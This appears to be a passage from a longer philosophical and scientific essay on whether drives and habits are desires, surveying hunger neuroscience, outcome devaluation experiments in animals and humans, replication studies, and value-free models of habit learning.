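The salt drugs worked because a few kinds of cell detect the body's signals. Robinson and Berridge explain that the hormone aldosterone acts on neurons in and near the amygdala and in the hindbrain, while the hormone angiotensin II acts on thirst-related cells in the forebrain. *Signal Transduction of Mineralocorticoid and Angiotensin II Receptors* reports that angiotensin II also raises activity in the nucleus accumbens and in the midbrain area where many dopamine neurons lie. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity. When sodium-depleted rats met the salt lever, Fos in part of the accumbens rose by 1,700% compared with rats in a normal state. Sodium depletion without the lever had smaller effects in fewer places.

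Hunger has an even clearer trigger, the AgRP neurons at the base of the hypothalamus, which become active when an animal lacks food. In 2011 Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson used light to activate these neurons in well-fed mice, which began eating voraciously within minutes, without training. Activating about 800 of the mouse brain's roughly 70 million neurons was enough to produce this effect.

The activity of these cells is not a gauge of how much food the body needs. In 2015 Zachary Knight's laboratory reported that they fall quiet within seconds of a hungry mouse detecting food, before it has eaten anything. The laboratory later found that activating them for a while before food is available, and then stopping, still makes a mouse eat when food arrives. So the drive to eat outlasts the activity that started it, and some other part of the brain must keep it going.

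Allen and colleagues (2019) recorded about 24,000 neurons in 34 brain regions while 21 thirsty mice responded to an odour that signalled water, and kept recording as the mice drank their fill. In thirsty mice, activity triggered by the odour spread rapidly through the brain. Before the odour came, a pattern of activity across the recorded regions reflected how thirsty the animal was, and this pattern governed how far the response spread. When the researchers activated a small group of thirst-sensing cells in sated mice, activity across the brain returned to its thirsty pattern.

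A group of cells can sustain a drive such as aggression for a while. Activating neurons in one part of the hypothalamus makes a male mouse attack other mice, and even inanimate objects. Nair and colleagues (2023) found that one weighted combination of these cells' activity rose as fights escalated, then faded with a time constant of more than 50 seconds. At a time constant of 50 seconds, 82% of the activity remains after 10 seconds, whereas almost none would remain at a time constant of one second. Mice in which this neural activity lasted longer were also more aggressive.

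In 2024 Vinograd and colleagues tested this by exciting chosen cells in mice that were watching a fight. When they pushed activity along the slow combination, the pulses added up and the change persisted, but when they pushed it in another direction, it soon returned to where it had been. This resembles the experiment suggested above for goals in the PFC, and it includes a control push. But the mice could only watch, so the experiment tested how the cells store the state, not whether the push would have started an attack.

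A drive can therefore have a small, dedicated trigger and change activity throughout the brain at the same time. The trigger, here the AgRP cells, meets some of the conditions for explicit representation. An experimenter can change it separately, the mouse's behaviour follows, and the cells' total activity is easy to read. But that activity doesn't have one fixed meaning, since it drops both when a mouse has eaten and when it has merely found food. The cells may set off the brain-wide change without representing anything, and a fuller representation of the mouse's motivation, if there is one, may lie in the brain-wide pattern.

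### Whether hunger is a desire

Butlin (2017) argues in *Why Hunger is not a Desire* that hunger is a basic drive rather than a desire, because drives and desires influence action differently. The evidence comes from experiments on incentive learning, in which an animal has to learn what an outcome is worth to it in a given bodily state. In a 1992 experiment by Bernard Balleine, rats learned to press a lever for a new food that they had never eaten while hungry. Making them hungry led them to visit the food tray more often, but not to press the lever more. They pressed more only after they had eaten the food while hungry.

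According to this argument, hunger affects the desire for food indirectly. If hunger were itself the desire, it should have made the rats press at once. Instead it seems to change how rewarding the food is when the rat eats it. The rat learns from this that the food is worth having, and the resulting state is the desire that guides its pressing.

Matthen (2023), in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, replies that hunger is a desire to eat, because it is enough, without any other state, to give a person a reason to eat. Someone engrossed in a difficult paper may not notice her hunger, and so may not eat. Someone due at an examination notices it and decides to wait. Hunger thus competes with a person's other reasons as desires do, unlike a compulsion or a reflex. Matthen notes that a dog eats from its bowl without knowing that food restores its energy.

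The lever-pressing rats are less of a problem for this view than they appear, because a general desire to eat doesn't tell an animal which foods will satisfy it. Similarly, a person who wants to stay awake won't order coffee if she knows nothing about caffeine. Butlin could answer that these rats had eaten the food and knew how to get it, but lacked an evaluation of it. The disagreement is then over whether eating while hungry teaches a rat a fact about the food or gives the food a new value, and lever presses alone can't settle that.

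Schroeder takes a third position, treating hunger as a passing desire that derives from a standing desire, based in the hypothalamus, to keep the body at its set points. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds it a stretch to say that a hungry child who reaches for a roll wants it only as a means to maintaining those set points. Matthen adds that food rewards an animal well before its blood sugar recovers, so the animal seems to want eating itself.

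The experiments on the salt rats and Balleine's rats suggest that a drive can affect behaviour in two ways. It can immediately change how strongly a familiar cue attracts an animal, and it can change what the animal will work for once it has tasted the result. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers (2025) similarly distinguishes desires that consist in feeling from the goal states that many philosophers confuse with them. Such a division threatens the reward theory by its own method. Natural kindists hold that a scientific term should be dropped if it turns out to cover two different kinds of thing, as "jade" covers two minerals. If cue-driven "wanting" and the learned value of an outcome are two kinds of state, "desire" may be such a term.

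## The outcome devaluation test in animals and people

Balleine's rats worked harder for a new food only after they had eaten it while hungry, so their lever pressing depended on what they had learned about the food's worth. But a rat that has pressed a lever thousands of times may keep pressing just because the lever is there, however little it now wants the food. The two kinds of rat behave alike as long as the food is good, so to tell them apart, an experimenter has to make the food unappealing and see which rat stops pressing. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson turned this idea into a standard test around 1980, and researchers still use it to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits.

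### How the test works

Suppose a hungry rat learns that pressing a lever brings food pellets and pulling a chain brings sugar water. After a few sessions it does each about ten times a minute. The experimenter removes the lever and chain and makes the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rat eat them until it stops or by injecting it after a meal of pellets with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The experimenter then returns the lever and chain for ten minutes, during which neither brings anything. If the rat now presses three times a minute and pulls eight times, it passes the test. If it does each eight times a minute, it fails, and learning theorists call its pressing a habit.

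The test includes a second food because a full or queasy rat might be sluggish in general. Sluggishness would reduce both actions, so only a difference between them shows that the rat connects the lever with pellets.

The devaluation has to happen away from the lever. If the rat felt sick just after pressing, the nausea could act as a punishment and weaken the pressing directly, even in a rat that doesn't know what the lever brings. Withholding food in the final stage prevents a similar problem, since a rat that pressed and got a pellet it now disliked could learn on the spot to stop. Without pellets, a rat that presses less because of the devaluation has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are no longer worth having. Pressing also fades simply because it brings nothing, so the test must be short.

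Satiety wears off, so an experimenter can test the same animal twice, once after it has eaten its fill of each food. But satiety also reduces hunger in general. Pairing a food with nausea puts an animal off that food for much longer, though the experimenter has to check afterwards that the animal refuses it.

Robinson and Berridge did not give their salt rats this test. The lever signalled the salt water, but nothing the rats did to it produced any, so their rush towards it doesn't show that they knew what an action would produce.

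### The belief and desire criteria

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for attributing an animal's action to a belief and a desire. The action must depend on the animal's knowledge that the action causes the outcome (the belief criterion) and on the outcome being a goal for the animal at the time (the desire criterion). The devaluation test provides evidence for both. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, making an outcome less attractive should directly reduce an action only if the agent knows that the action produces the outcome and uses its current evaluation of the outcome to decide whether to act.

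Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the belief criterion. In the 1980s Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway with a food bowl that retreated twice as fast as they ran towards it and came closer when they ran away. The chicks kept chasing the bowl. They were hungry and the food attracted them, but their running did not depend on its effect.

An animal that fails the devaluation test may not know what the lever brings, or it may know this but not evaluate the food afresh, so the failure doesn't show which criterion the animal fails. An experimenter can test for the belief about the lever more directly by changing what pressing does. In an omission test, for example, food arrives regularly unless the animal presses, and each press delays it. An animal should stop pressing if its behavior depends on the consequences.

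### How much training makes a habit

Rats pass the devaluation test after moderate training, as Adams and Dickinson showed in 1981. Adams then found that rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed the lever less after he devalued the food, but rats that had earned 500 did not. According to the usual explanation, each rewarded press strengthens a link between the sight of the lever and the act of pressing, until the link can produce the press without any thought of food. Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, give the example of a driver who means to go to her new office but turns left at a crossroads, as she did for years on the way to the old one.

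*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After initial training, a drink became available every 30 seconds on average, and one group spent two days on this schedule while the other spent seven. Before one test, each mouse had 45 minutes of free access to the flavour it had been working for, to devalue it. Before another, it had the other flavour, which filled it up without devaluing the drink it worked for. Each mouse's score was its presses on the devalued day divided by its total presses on both days, so a score of 0.5 means devaluation made no difference. A mouse that pressed 10 times on the devalued day and 30 times on the other would score 0.25. The briefly trained mice pressed much less on the devalued day, while the others pressed about equally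 on both. In an omission test, the mice with more training also pressed more, and so earned fewer drinks.

But long training does not always produce habits. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) report that rats' goal-directed control seemed, if anything, to increase with practice. Their rats worked on a ratio schedule, in which the reward depends on the number of presses. If ten presses earn a pellet on average, a rat that speeds up from 20 presses a minute to 40 goes from two pellets a minute to four. On an interval schedule, like the one the mice had, a pellet becomes available after a certain time and waits for the next press. If this happens every 30 seconds on average, the rat gets just under two pellets a minute at either speed. It has little evidence that pressing faster earns more food, which may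 be why its pressing becomes independent of the food's value sooner than on a ratio schedule.

Habits can also form very quickly. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the cage at the start of every trial, which gave the rats a clear signal to press. The rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but became insensitive within a few more. The number of presses is therefore only one influence on whether a rat is sensitive to devaluation.

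### Two parts of the striatum

Damage to different parts of the striatum has opposite effects on the test. In 2004 Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine destroyed the dorsolateral striatum, its upper outer part, in rats. They then gave the rats training that made healthy rats keep working for a devalued food. The rats with this damage worked less for it. The following year, with Sean Ostlund, they destroyed the rear of the dorsomedial striatum, the upper inner part. After training that left healthy rats sensitive to devaluation, the rats with this damage kept working for the devalued food. This double dissociation is the main reason many researchers believe that goal-directed actions and habits depend on two systems that develop side by side.

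Manusky and colleagues inhibited the dorsolateral striatum with a drug instead of destroying it. Mice with long training then became sensitive again to both devaluation and the reversed rule in the omission test. This suggests that the mice still knew about the drink and its worth, but that this knowledge no longer controlled their pressing while the dorsolateral striatum was working.

The human evidence is only correlational. The caudate and the posterior putamen are thought to be the nearest human counterparts of the dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum, respectively. De Wit and colleagues cite brain-scan evidence that people with stronger connections between the caudate and the ventromedial PFC did better on a devaluation task, while those with stronger connections between the posterior putamen and the premotor cortex did worse.

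### Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex

In 2004 Alicia Izquierdo, Robin Suda and Elisabeth Murray tested monkeys that had learned which objects hid which of two foods. After eating their fill of one food, healthy monkeys mostly chose objects that hid the other. Monkeys with damage to the OFC on both sides chose those objects much less often. Monkeys with such damage can still choose the food they want when they can see the foods, so they seem to have trouble using an object to work out the current value of the food it hides. In 2013 Peter Rudebeck and colleagues confirmed the effect with a more precise method that kills cells but spares passing fibres. Damage to passing fibres therefore doesn't explain this problem, though it may explain the slowness to adjust when the rewarded and unrewarded options are switched.

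The monkeys' task tests what an object predicts more than what an action achieves. Ostlund and Balleine reported in 2007 that rats with OFC damage still pressed a lever less for a devalued food, but when a cue signaled that food, they went to the food tray as often as they had before it was devalued. This suggests that in rats the OFC matters for the value of what a cue predicts but not for the value of what an action earns. The object test alone can't show whether the same is true of monkeys.

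In people, damage to the ventromedial PFC impairs performance on this test. Reber and colleagues (2017) taught people two actions that brought different foods, then let them eat one food until they had had enough. Healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain shifted away from the action that led to that food, but patients with ventromedial damage did not. Brain scans fit this result. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* reports that Valentin and colleagues fed volunteers one of two foods to satiety and found that the signal in a lower part of the OFC then fell for the action that led to that food. We cannot tell from either finding whether the patients had lost track of the food's worth or of which action brought it.

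### Can laboratory training give people habits?

Tricomi and colleagues (2009) were the first to report that long training makes people insensitive to devaluation. Their volunteers pressed keys to earn chocolate sweets or corn chips, with a different abstract image on the screen for each snack. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and went back to the keys, which no longer delivered snacks. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they were tired of, while the three-day group kept pressing. De Wit and colleagues put the size of this effect at 0.78, large enough that a study of 16 people would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Brain scans during the task showed that activity in the posterior putamen rose with practice.

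Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through long training, in a total of 304 people. A Bayes factor of 4 in the table means that the data were about four times as likely if training made no difference to the effect of devaluation as if it did. A value below 1 means that the data were more likely if training did make a difference.

| Action | People | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value | Bayes factor against an effect of training |
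|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenter disconnected one electrode | 1.8 |
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenter removed one earpiece | 0.7 |
| Pressing a key for pictures of coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | A "stock market crash" made some coins a loss | 4.0 |
| Pressing a key for snacks, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days | Eating one snack to satiety | 4.0 |
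| Pressing a key for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days | Eating one snack to satiety | 3.7 |

Participants mostly passed the test, however long they had trained. In the shock experiment, responses to the signal for the disconnected electrode fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other signal. In the noise experiment, people with 48 trials per signal adjusted less than people with four, a slight hint that training had an effect. But people with 96 trials did not differ from those with four, so it is hard to attribute the difference to practice.

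The two snack experiments are the most informative because they copied the original closely. In New York, the three-day group made about 8,600 presses in training and the one-day group about 1,900. After devaluation, the one-day group's pressing rose by 0.42 presses per second for the snack they still wanted and fell by 0.24 for the other, a gap of 0.66. The three-day group's gap was 0.84, so they were, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation. In Amsterdam, the two groups' gaps were 1.41 and 1.39. Both groups kept pressing somewhat for the devalued snack, which might reflect habit, but how much they did so did not depend on the amount of training.

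De Wit and colleagues mention two differences that could explain the original result. They told their volunteers every day that they didn't have to press if they didn't want more snacks, while Tricomi and colleagues said so only on the first day. The original three-day group had heard this two days before the test, and the one-day group on the same day. The original study also took place in a scanner, where noise and stress might have encouraged habits. With groups of 15 and 16, the original effect could have been due to chance.

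### Habits in a day, or people who still want the snack

*Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger replication in several laboratories, with Tricomi as a coauthor. The planned analysis found that one day and three days of training led to similar reductions in pressing for the devalued snack. Gera and colleagues found almost the same result in a further replication with 123 people in a scanner, so the stress of scanning probably doesn't explain the original effect.

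However, both teams also grouped people by how much they had adjusted, and found that most people in both training groups had hardly changed their pressing. Pool and colleagues concluded that the task produces habits within a day, so two more days of training add little. They also reported that people with more stress and anxiety were more likely to ignore the change in value.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) propose instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. A person who is full of corn chips may want to earn more for later, since nobody makes her eat them during the test. She may have stopped eating early out of embarrassment, or she may press keys because there is nothing else to do. In each case she is pursuing a goal that the experimenter mistakes for a habit.

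To avoid these problems, the researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. After one or three days of training, 107 students read that a crisis had struck and that collecting gold would now reduce their pay. The researchers calculated how much more each person's pressing fell for gold than for diamonds. Someone who slowed from four presses per second to one for gold but stayed at four for diamonds would score 3, while a score near 0 would look like habit. This time 71 people clearly adjusted, and most of the other 36 adjusted a little. Longer training did not make habits more common here either. The less sensitive group of 36 included 24 of the 55 people trained for one day and 12 of the 52 trained for three. This is some evidence against the idea that one day already produces the strongest possible habit, since two more days should not have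 weakened it.

The direct evidence for weak devaluation is more modest. People who rated gold as less unpleasant after the announcement adjusted less, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data and found corresponding correlations of 0.20 for Pool and colleagues and 0.28 for Gera and colleagues. Correlations of this size explain at most about a tenth of the variation between people in how much they adjusted, though pleasantness ratings are rough measures and may hide a stronger link. Losing money is also a very obvious reason to stop, so it may have prompted people to think about what they were doing and suppressed real habits that a gradual loss of appetite would have left intact.

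Laboratory training may also be too short to form habits. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, and some took 254. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* adds that laboratory training is unusually concentrated and takes place in surroundings unlike everyday life.

### Putting people under time pressure

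Another explanation is that people form habits but override them when they have time to think. In 2019 Hardwick and colleagues tested this by teaching people which response went with each signal, then changing the correct response for some signals. With little time to prepare, people tended to give the old response, more so after longer training, but with more time these errors disappeared. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a similar pattern when people switched between two sets of responses. Extra practice with one set biased them towards it when they answered within about a second, but the bias had largely gone at around three seconds.

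These tasks don't devalue anything, so Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) tested whether time pressure would reveal habits in a devaluation test too (*Does time pressure reveal habits?*). Online volunteers helped a character called Sam contact four organisations by phone or bicycle, for which he was rewarded with pictures of people or nature. They practised for 1,440 trials over six days. On the seventh day, 29 of them learned that Sam was bored of one kind of picture, so they should not respond to the organisations that led to it. Another 28 took a remapping test, in which two organisations now had to be contacted by the other method. In both tests, the organisation appeared 0.2 to 1.4 seconds before the last of three tones, on which people had to respond.

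Training still strongly affected people's responses in the remapping test. With less than half a second to prepare, they were right on 64% of the changed trials and 89% of the unchanged ones. With more than 1.1 seconds, they gave the old response 28 percentage points less often.

In the devaluation test, people with less than half a second pressed on only about 17% of the trials they should have ignored. Extra time did not reduce these errors, which rose slightly, mainly because of two people who seem not to have followed the instruction. But hurried people also held back on about 21% of the trials where they should have pressed. To allow for this, Rafei and colleagues used a habit index,

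1 − (share of valued trials with a press − share of devalued trials with a press).

The index is 0 for someone who always presses for the valued picture and never for the other, and 1 for someone who presses equally often for both. At the shortest times it was 1 − (0.79 − 0.17) = 0.38, and with more time it fell by at most about 0.06. The matching index for remapping fell from about 0.50 to 0.10.

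Different people took the two tests, and no group had short training, so we can't firmly attribute the errors to practice. The devaluation may also have been weak, because the researchers did not check whether volunteers cared that Sam was bored. Still, after the same training, the two tests gave quite different results for how strongly habits competed with the instructions. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) found an even wider mismatch in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*. They gave people six tasks meant to measure habit, two of them devaluation tasks, and found no evidence that the tasks measured the same thing or that any of them predicted the habits people reported in daily life.

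### What a pass or a fail shows

If the controls are sound, passing the test shows that an action is sensitive to the current value of its outcome. It also shows that the animal had learned something that connects the action with that outcome, because otherwise it could not know which action to reduce. Habit may still play a part, since a person may feel a strong pull towards the old response and hold it back, as the remapping results suggest people do when they have time.

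Failing the test is harder to interpret than passing it, because a habit is only one possible cause. The devaluation may not have worked, the person may be pressing for some other reason, or she may never have learned which action produced which outcome. In many human tasks every outcome earns points during training, so a player can do perfectly by learning only which key to press. Watson and colleagues designed a game to prevent this. Vehicles carried different ice creams, and the ones worth collecting changed from block to block, so players had to learn what each vehicle carried. They made more mistakes when an outcome's value differed from its value in training. After extra practice they said their responses felt more automatic, but the responses were no less flexible.

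People can also forget the outcomes. In the devaluation group studied by Rafei and colleagues, scores on a quiz about which organisation led to which picture fell from 93% to 79% over the six days. This forgetting might be part of how habits form, or it might make people fail the devaluation test without having formed a habit.

Even a genuine failure on the test may reflect either a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. De Wit and colleagues think this distinction matters for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients do badly on devaluation tests, and researchers have often taken this as a sign of excessive habits. But if extra training doesn't make healthy people fail, the test may mainly measure goal-directed control, and the patients' problem may be that this control is weak.

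Neither result shows the format in which the brain stores an outcome or its value. Suppose one rat's brain keeps a number for how much it wants pellets, lowers the number after a large meal, and uses it before each press. In a second rat, the sight of the lever leads to pressing through cells that respond to the taste of pellets. These cells respond less as the rat eats, which weakens the path from lever to pressing, so after the same meal this rat also presses less. Both rats pass the test, but the second rat's brain represents the taste of pellets without holding a value that other circuits could read.

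In terms of the five conditions, passing the test is some evidence that the brain carries information about the outcome and uses it. The evidence is indirect because a meal changes the whole animal, not just one inner state. When an animal loses interest in pellets but not in sugar water, its behaviour also shows that one want can change without another, though the two wants might still overlap in the brain.

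Failing the test doesn't show that explicit representation is absent either. A man who has decided to give up milk may still buy it because it is on the shopping list he wrote last week. The list is explicit, since anyone can read it or cross out an item, but it is out of date. A habit might likewise come from an explicit instruction or stored value that hasn't been updated, or it might be only a strong connection between seeing a lever and pressing it. Both would make a rat press for pellets it no longer wants.

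## Whether habitual behaviour expresses a desire

One model of habit relies on stored values that go out of date, while another links situations directly to actions without using values. The two models predict the same behaviour in many experiments.

### Stored values and mere repetition

The older model comes from *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005). In this model, the brain stores ("caches") one number for each action in each situation, an estimate of the reward that the action will eventually bring. For a hungry rat facing a lever, the number might be 1 for pressing and 0 for checking the food tray. Once a pellet has dropped, the numbers are reversed. The number doesn't specify that the reward is pellets. If the rat then eats its fill of pellets somewhere else, the number for pressing when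 the tray is empty stays at 1 until the rat presses again and finds out what happens.

Daw and colleagues add a planning system, which remembers what each action leads to and works out the consequences step by step, so it can take account of the meal at once. They suggest that the brain uses whichever system gives the more certain estimate. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so it controls behaviour early in training. But each step of planning adds some error, while looking up a stored number adds almost none, so after enough practice the stored number becomes the better guide to actions several steps from the reward. This would explain why overtrained rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want but check the food tray less, since the tray is only one step from the food. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence about the tray is weaker.

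In *Habits without values* (2019), Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig leave reward out of the habit altogether. Each time an animal takes an action in some situation, the strength H of that habit moves a fraction α of the way towards 1:

H ← H + α(1 − H).

The habits for the actions the rat didn't take weaken by the same fraction. If α is 0.1 and H starts at zero, H is 0.1 after one press, 0.19 after two and 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, after 20. A simple version of the cached-value rule, Q ← Q + α(r − Q), has a similar form but includes r, the worth of the press's outcome. The table applies both rules to the same rat.

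| What has happened | Cached value Q | Habit strength H |
|---|---|---|
| 20 presses, each earning a pellet worth 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 20 presses, each earning a pellet worth 4 | 3.51 | 0.88 |
| 20 presses for pellets worth 1, then a large meal of pellets | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The same, then 10 presses that bring nothing | 0.31 | 0.96 |

Neither the cached value nor the strength of the value-free habit changes after the meal, so a rat that relied on either one would fail the devaluation test. With each unrewarded press, the cached value then falls but the value-free habit gets stronger, so a rat with a value-free habit stops only if a separate goal-directed system takes over.

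That goal-directed system also explains why habits are usually sensible. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that the habit system counts every action, including those the goal-directed system chose, so an action that an animal often takes for a good reason gradually becomes a habit. In their simulation, action A brought a reward half the time and action B never did, until the two swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon preferred B. The habit system took much longer to switch, favouring A until the simulated animal was choosing B fairly consistently.

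Miller and colleagues also cite brain scans in which cached values and planning involved largely the same circuits, mostly those that goal-directed behaviour needs. They conclude that cached values belong to goal-directed control and that habits are separate from both. Overlap in a scan is weak evidence, since neighbouring cells could have different functions.

### A dopamine signal that ignores reward

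The value-free rule needs a teaching signal equal to 1 − H, which measures how far the animal's action departed from what its past behaviour predicted. Theorists call this an action prediction error. In the example it is 1 at the rat's first press and 0.12 at its twenty-first, however good the pellets are.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal in mice that behaves this way. A mouse heard a burst of tones and went to a port on its left or right for a reward, depending on whether most of the tones were high or low. Dopamine in the tail (rear) of the striatum rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. This response shrank as the mouse learned the task, and was smaller if the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. It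 grew when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. An unusually large or small reward did not significantly change the response, whereas dopamine in the lower striatum changed as a reward prediction error should.

The researchers excluded eight mice whose recordings responded to reward, because they believed the optical fibres had missed the region. They checked the fibres' position in six of the eight. Excluding recordings because they responded to reward makes it less surprising that the rest did not, so the case depends more on the other results.

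When Greenstreet and colleagues used light to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum as a mouse made a choice, that choice didn't change, but over the session the mouse became more likely to respond the same way to the same sound. The mice showed no preference for a place where they had received the same stimulation, so it seems to have strengthened a response without making anything more attractive. Silencing the region's output cells had no effect early in training, but it did once a mouse was right on more than about 65% of trials.

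In the researchers' simulation, a learner with only this signal did not improve. It began by going left and right equally often and kept doing so. When the signal was combined with a system that learns from reward, learning was faster. The experiment changed the size of the reward but not whether the mice still wanted it, so the claim that these responses are habits in the devaluation sense depends on the model. But the experiment shows that dopamine can strengthen an action regardless of its value. Dopamine signals elsewhere in the striatum are not limited to reward either. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports dopamine signals in rats that reflected errors in predicting neutral cues.

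Repetition alone appears to have a real but small effect on people's choices. Nebe and colleagues trained 213 volunteers to choose between stimuli, separately varying how much each stimulus was worth and how often people chose it. In a later test, one unit of difference in worth multiplied the odds of a choice by about 9.6, while one unit of difference in past frequency multiplied them by about 1.25, though the two units aren't strictly comparable. Frequent choice did not make people like a stimulus more. Repetition also had a slight effect in a second task, in which people followed instructions and earned nothing for their choices. In the planned model comparison, learning from reward alone fitted most people best, but an exploratory comparison with one more model favoured a mixture of reward and repetition.

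### The argument that habits are not desires

These models suggest a short argument:

1. A desire for an outcome responds to how much the person wants that outcome now.
2. Habitual acts don't respond to that.
3. So habitual acts come from something other than a desire for their outcomes.

The argument doesn't depend on which model is right. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* explains that even on the cached-value model, people choose actions for their long-run value, not for how well they serve current needs and desires.

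The first premise is nearly trivial as stated, because how much someone wants an outcome now is just the strength of her desire for it. To be a substantive claim, it has to mean that a desire weakens when its object loses its appeal or when the person learns that the object is no good. Many desires don't reliably weaken in these cases, including a smoker's craving for cigarettes she no longer enjoys.

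The premise also assumes that the person acts to get some further result. Suppose a man takes up evening walks to lose weight, loses it, and goes on walking. By the devaluation test his walking is a habit, since the outcome he started it for no longer matters to him. But he may have come to want the walk itself. The argument can therefore show at most that a habitual act doesn't express a desire for the result that first motivated it.

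The second premise is true of particular occasions more than of kinds of act. In *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues describe mice that pressed the same lever for the same pellets in a goal-directed way in one setting and habitually in another. They also mention that an animal might switch rapidly between the two during a single test. Driving to work or having a coffee may therefore be habitual on some days and not on others.

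### Four everyday cases

If a habitual act expresses a desire for a result, the person will look for another way to get that result when the usual movement fails. They will not do so if a cue simply triggers the movement.

The argument is strongest for driving. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driver who takes her usual road although she knows construction has blocked it. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues imagine someone who sets out for the dry cleaner's and ends up at work. On one theory they discuss, a goal starts a chunk of behaviour, such as fastening the seat belt, changing gear and stopping at red lights, and the results of the individual steps are not evaluated. If a parked lorry stopped the second driver from turning towards work, she would remember the dry cleaner's rather than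 look for another way to work. So a desire to be at work doesn't explain the turn, although her desire to go to the dry cleaner's explains why she is in the car.

A defender of cached values could say that the turn still has a stored value and that this value is a kind of desire. But the value is for turning left at that junction, not for arriving anywhere, so the driver would desire to turn left for its own sake. She would deny having this desire, and it would vanish as soon as she noticed where she was.

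The popcorn case is less clear. A man at the cinema keeps eating from a bucket of stale popcorn, apparently without enjoying it. Perhaps the dark and the bucket on his lap trigger the reaching. He may also be hungry, or want something salty to chew, which stale popcorn provides. If someone put a bowl of fresh crisps beside him, a man who wanted something salty would probably switch, while a man acting from habit might keep eating the popcorn. When he has only the popcorn, his behaviour fits both explanations.

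A pianist's fluent playing is a harder case for the argument. She doesn't decide on each note, and after years of practice each movement seems to bring on the next. By the usual criteria, the movements are as habitual as anything people do. Yet she is playing the sonata because she wants to, and if a key stuck she would find another fingering. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), who defend the view that habits don't depend on goals, found in their analysis of action slips that people can combine habitual responses with pursuing a goal. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* similarly reports that people performed a practised sequence faster and with fewer errors, and that practice helped most when the sequence matched their goal.

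Now suppose that the composer has revised two bars, and the pianist means to play the new version but her fingers play the old one. The same mechanism produced all the notes, and it did what she wanted everywhere except in those two bars. It is misleading to conclude that habitual acts come from "something other than a desire", because the habit that produces the movements is usually how the desire gets carried out.

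Nebe and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether habits dominate substance use. Compulsive drug use can resemble an extreme form of habit, because the user continues despite consequences that should devalue the drug. A smoker may even light a cigarette without noticing and find another already burning in the ashtray. But a smoker who runs out at midnight may also search the house, borrow from a neighbour or drive to a petrol station she has never visited. A fixed response to a cue couldn't produce this behaviour, because she finds a new way to get cigarettes each time. Her behaviour suggests a strong desire that she may wish she didn't have, perhaps closer to Berridge's "wanting" than to a considered preference.

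Addiction can also damage planning. A person who fails to connect tonight's drink with tomorrow's hangover will keep drinking, and an experimenter may mistake this goal-directed but badly informed behaviour for habit. Researchers have also attributed obsessive-compulsive disorder to excessive habits, but *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* found that patients trained on sequences of movements did not reach automaticity sooner than healthy volunteers. Compulsion in general is therefore a poor example of action without desire.

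### Causing a habit, sustaining it and being one

People who reject the argument tend to offer one of three replies, each answering a different question: whether a desire caused the habit, whether a desire sustains it now, or whether the habit is itself a desire.

One reply is that a habit serves the standing desire that trained it. Greenstreet and colleagues similarly argue that associations in the tail of the striatum of their mice preserve a kind of long-term value, because they form through repetition of actions that the mice first took to get something of value. This explains well where most habits come from, but it explains less well what they are. A woman might set up a standing order to pay her rent because she wants to keep her flat. If she moves out and forgets to cancel it, the bank goes on paying. Her desire caused the payments and for a while they served it, but the standing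 order was never a desire. Some habits also don't begin with a desire for their outcome. In the unrewarded task that Nebe and colleagues used, the volunteers' choices had no outcome worth wanting, though the volunteers presumably wanted to follow the instructions and get paid.

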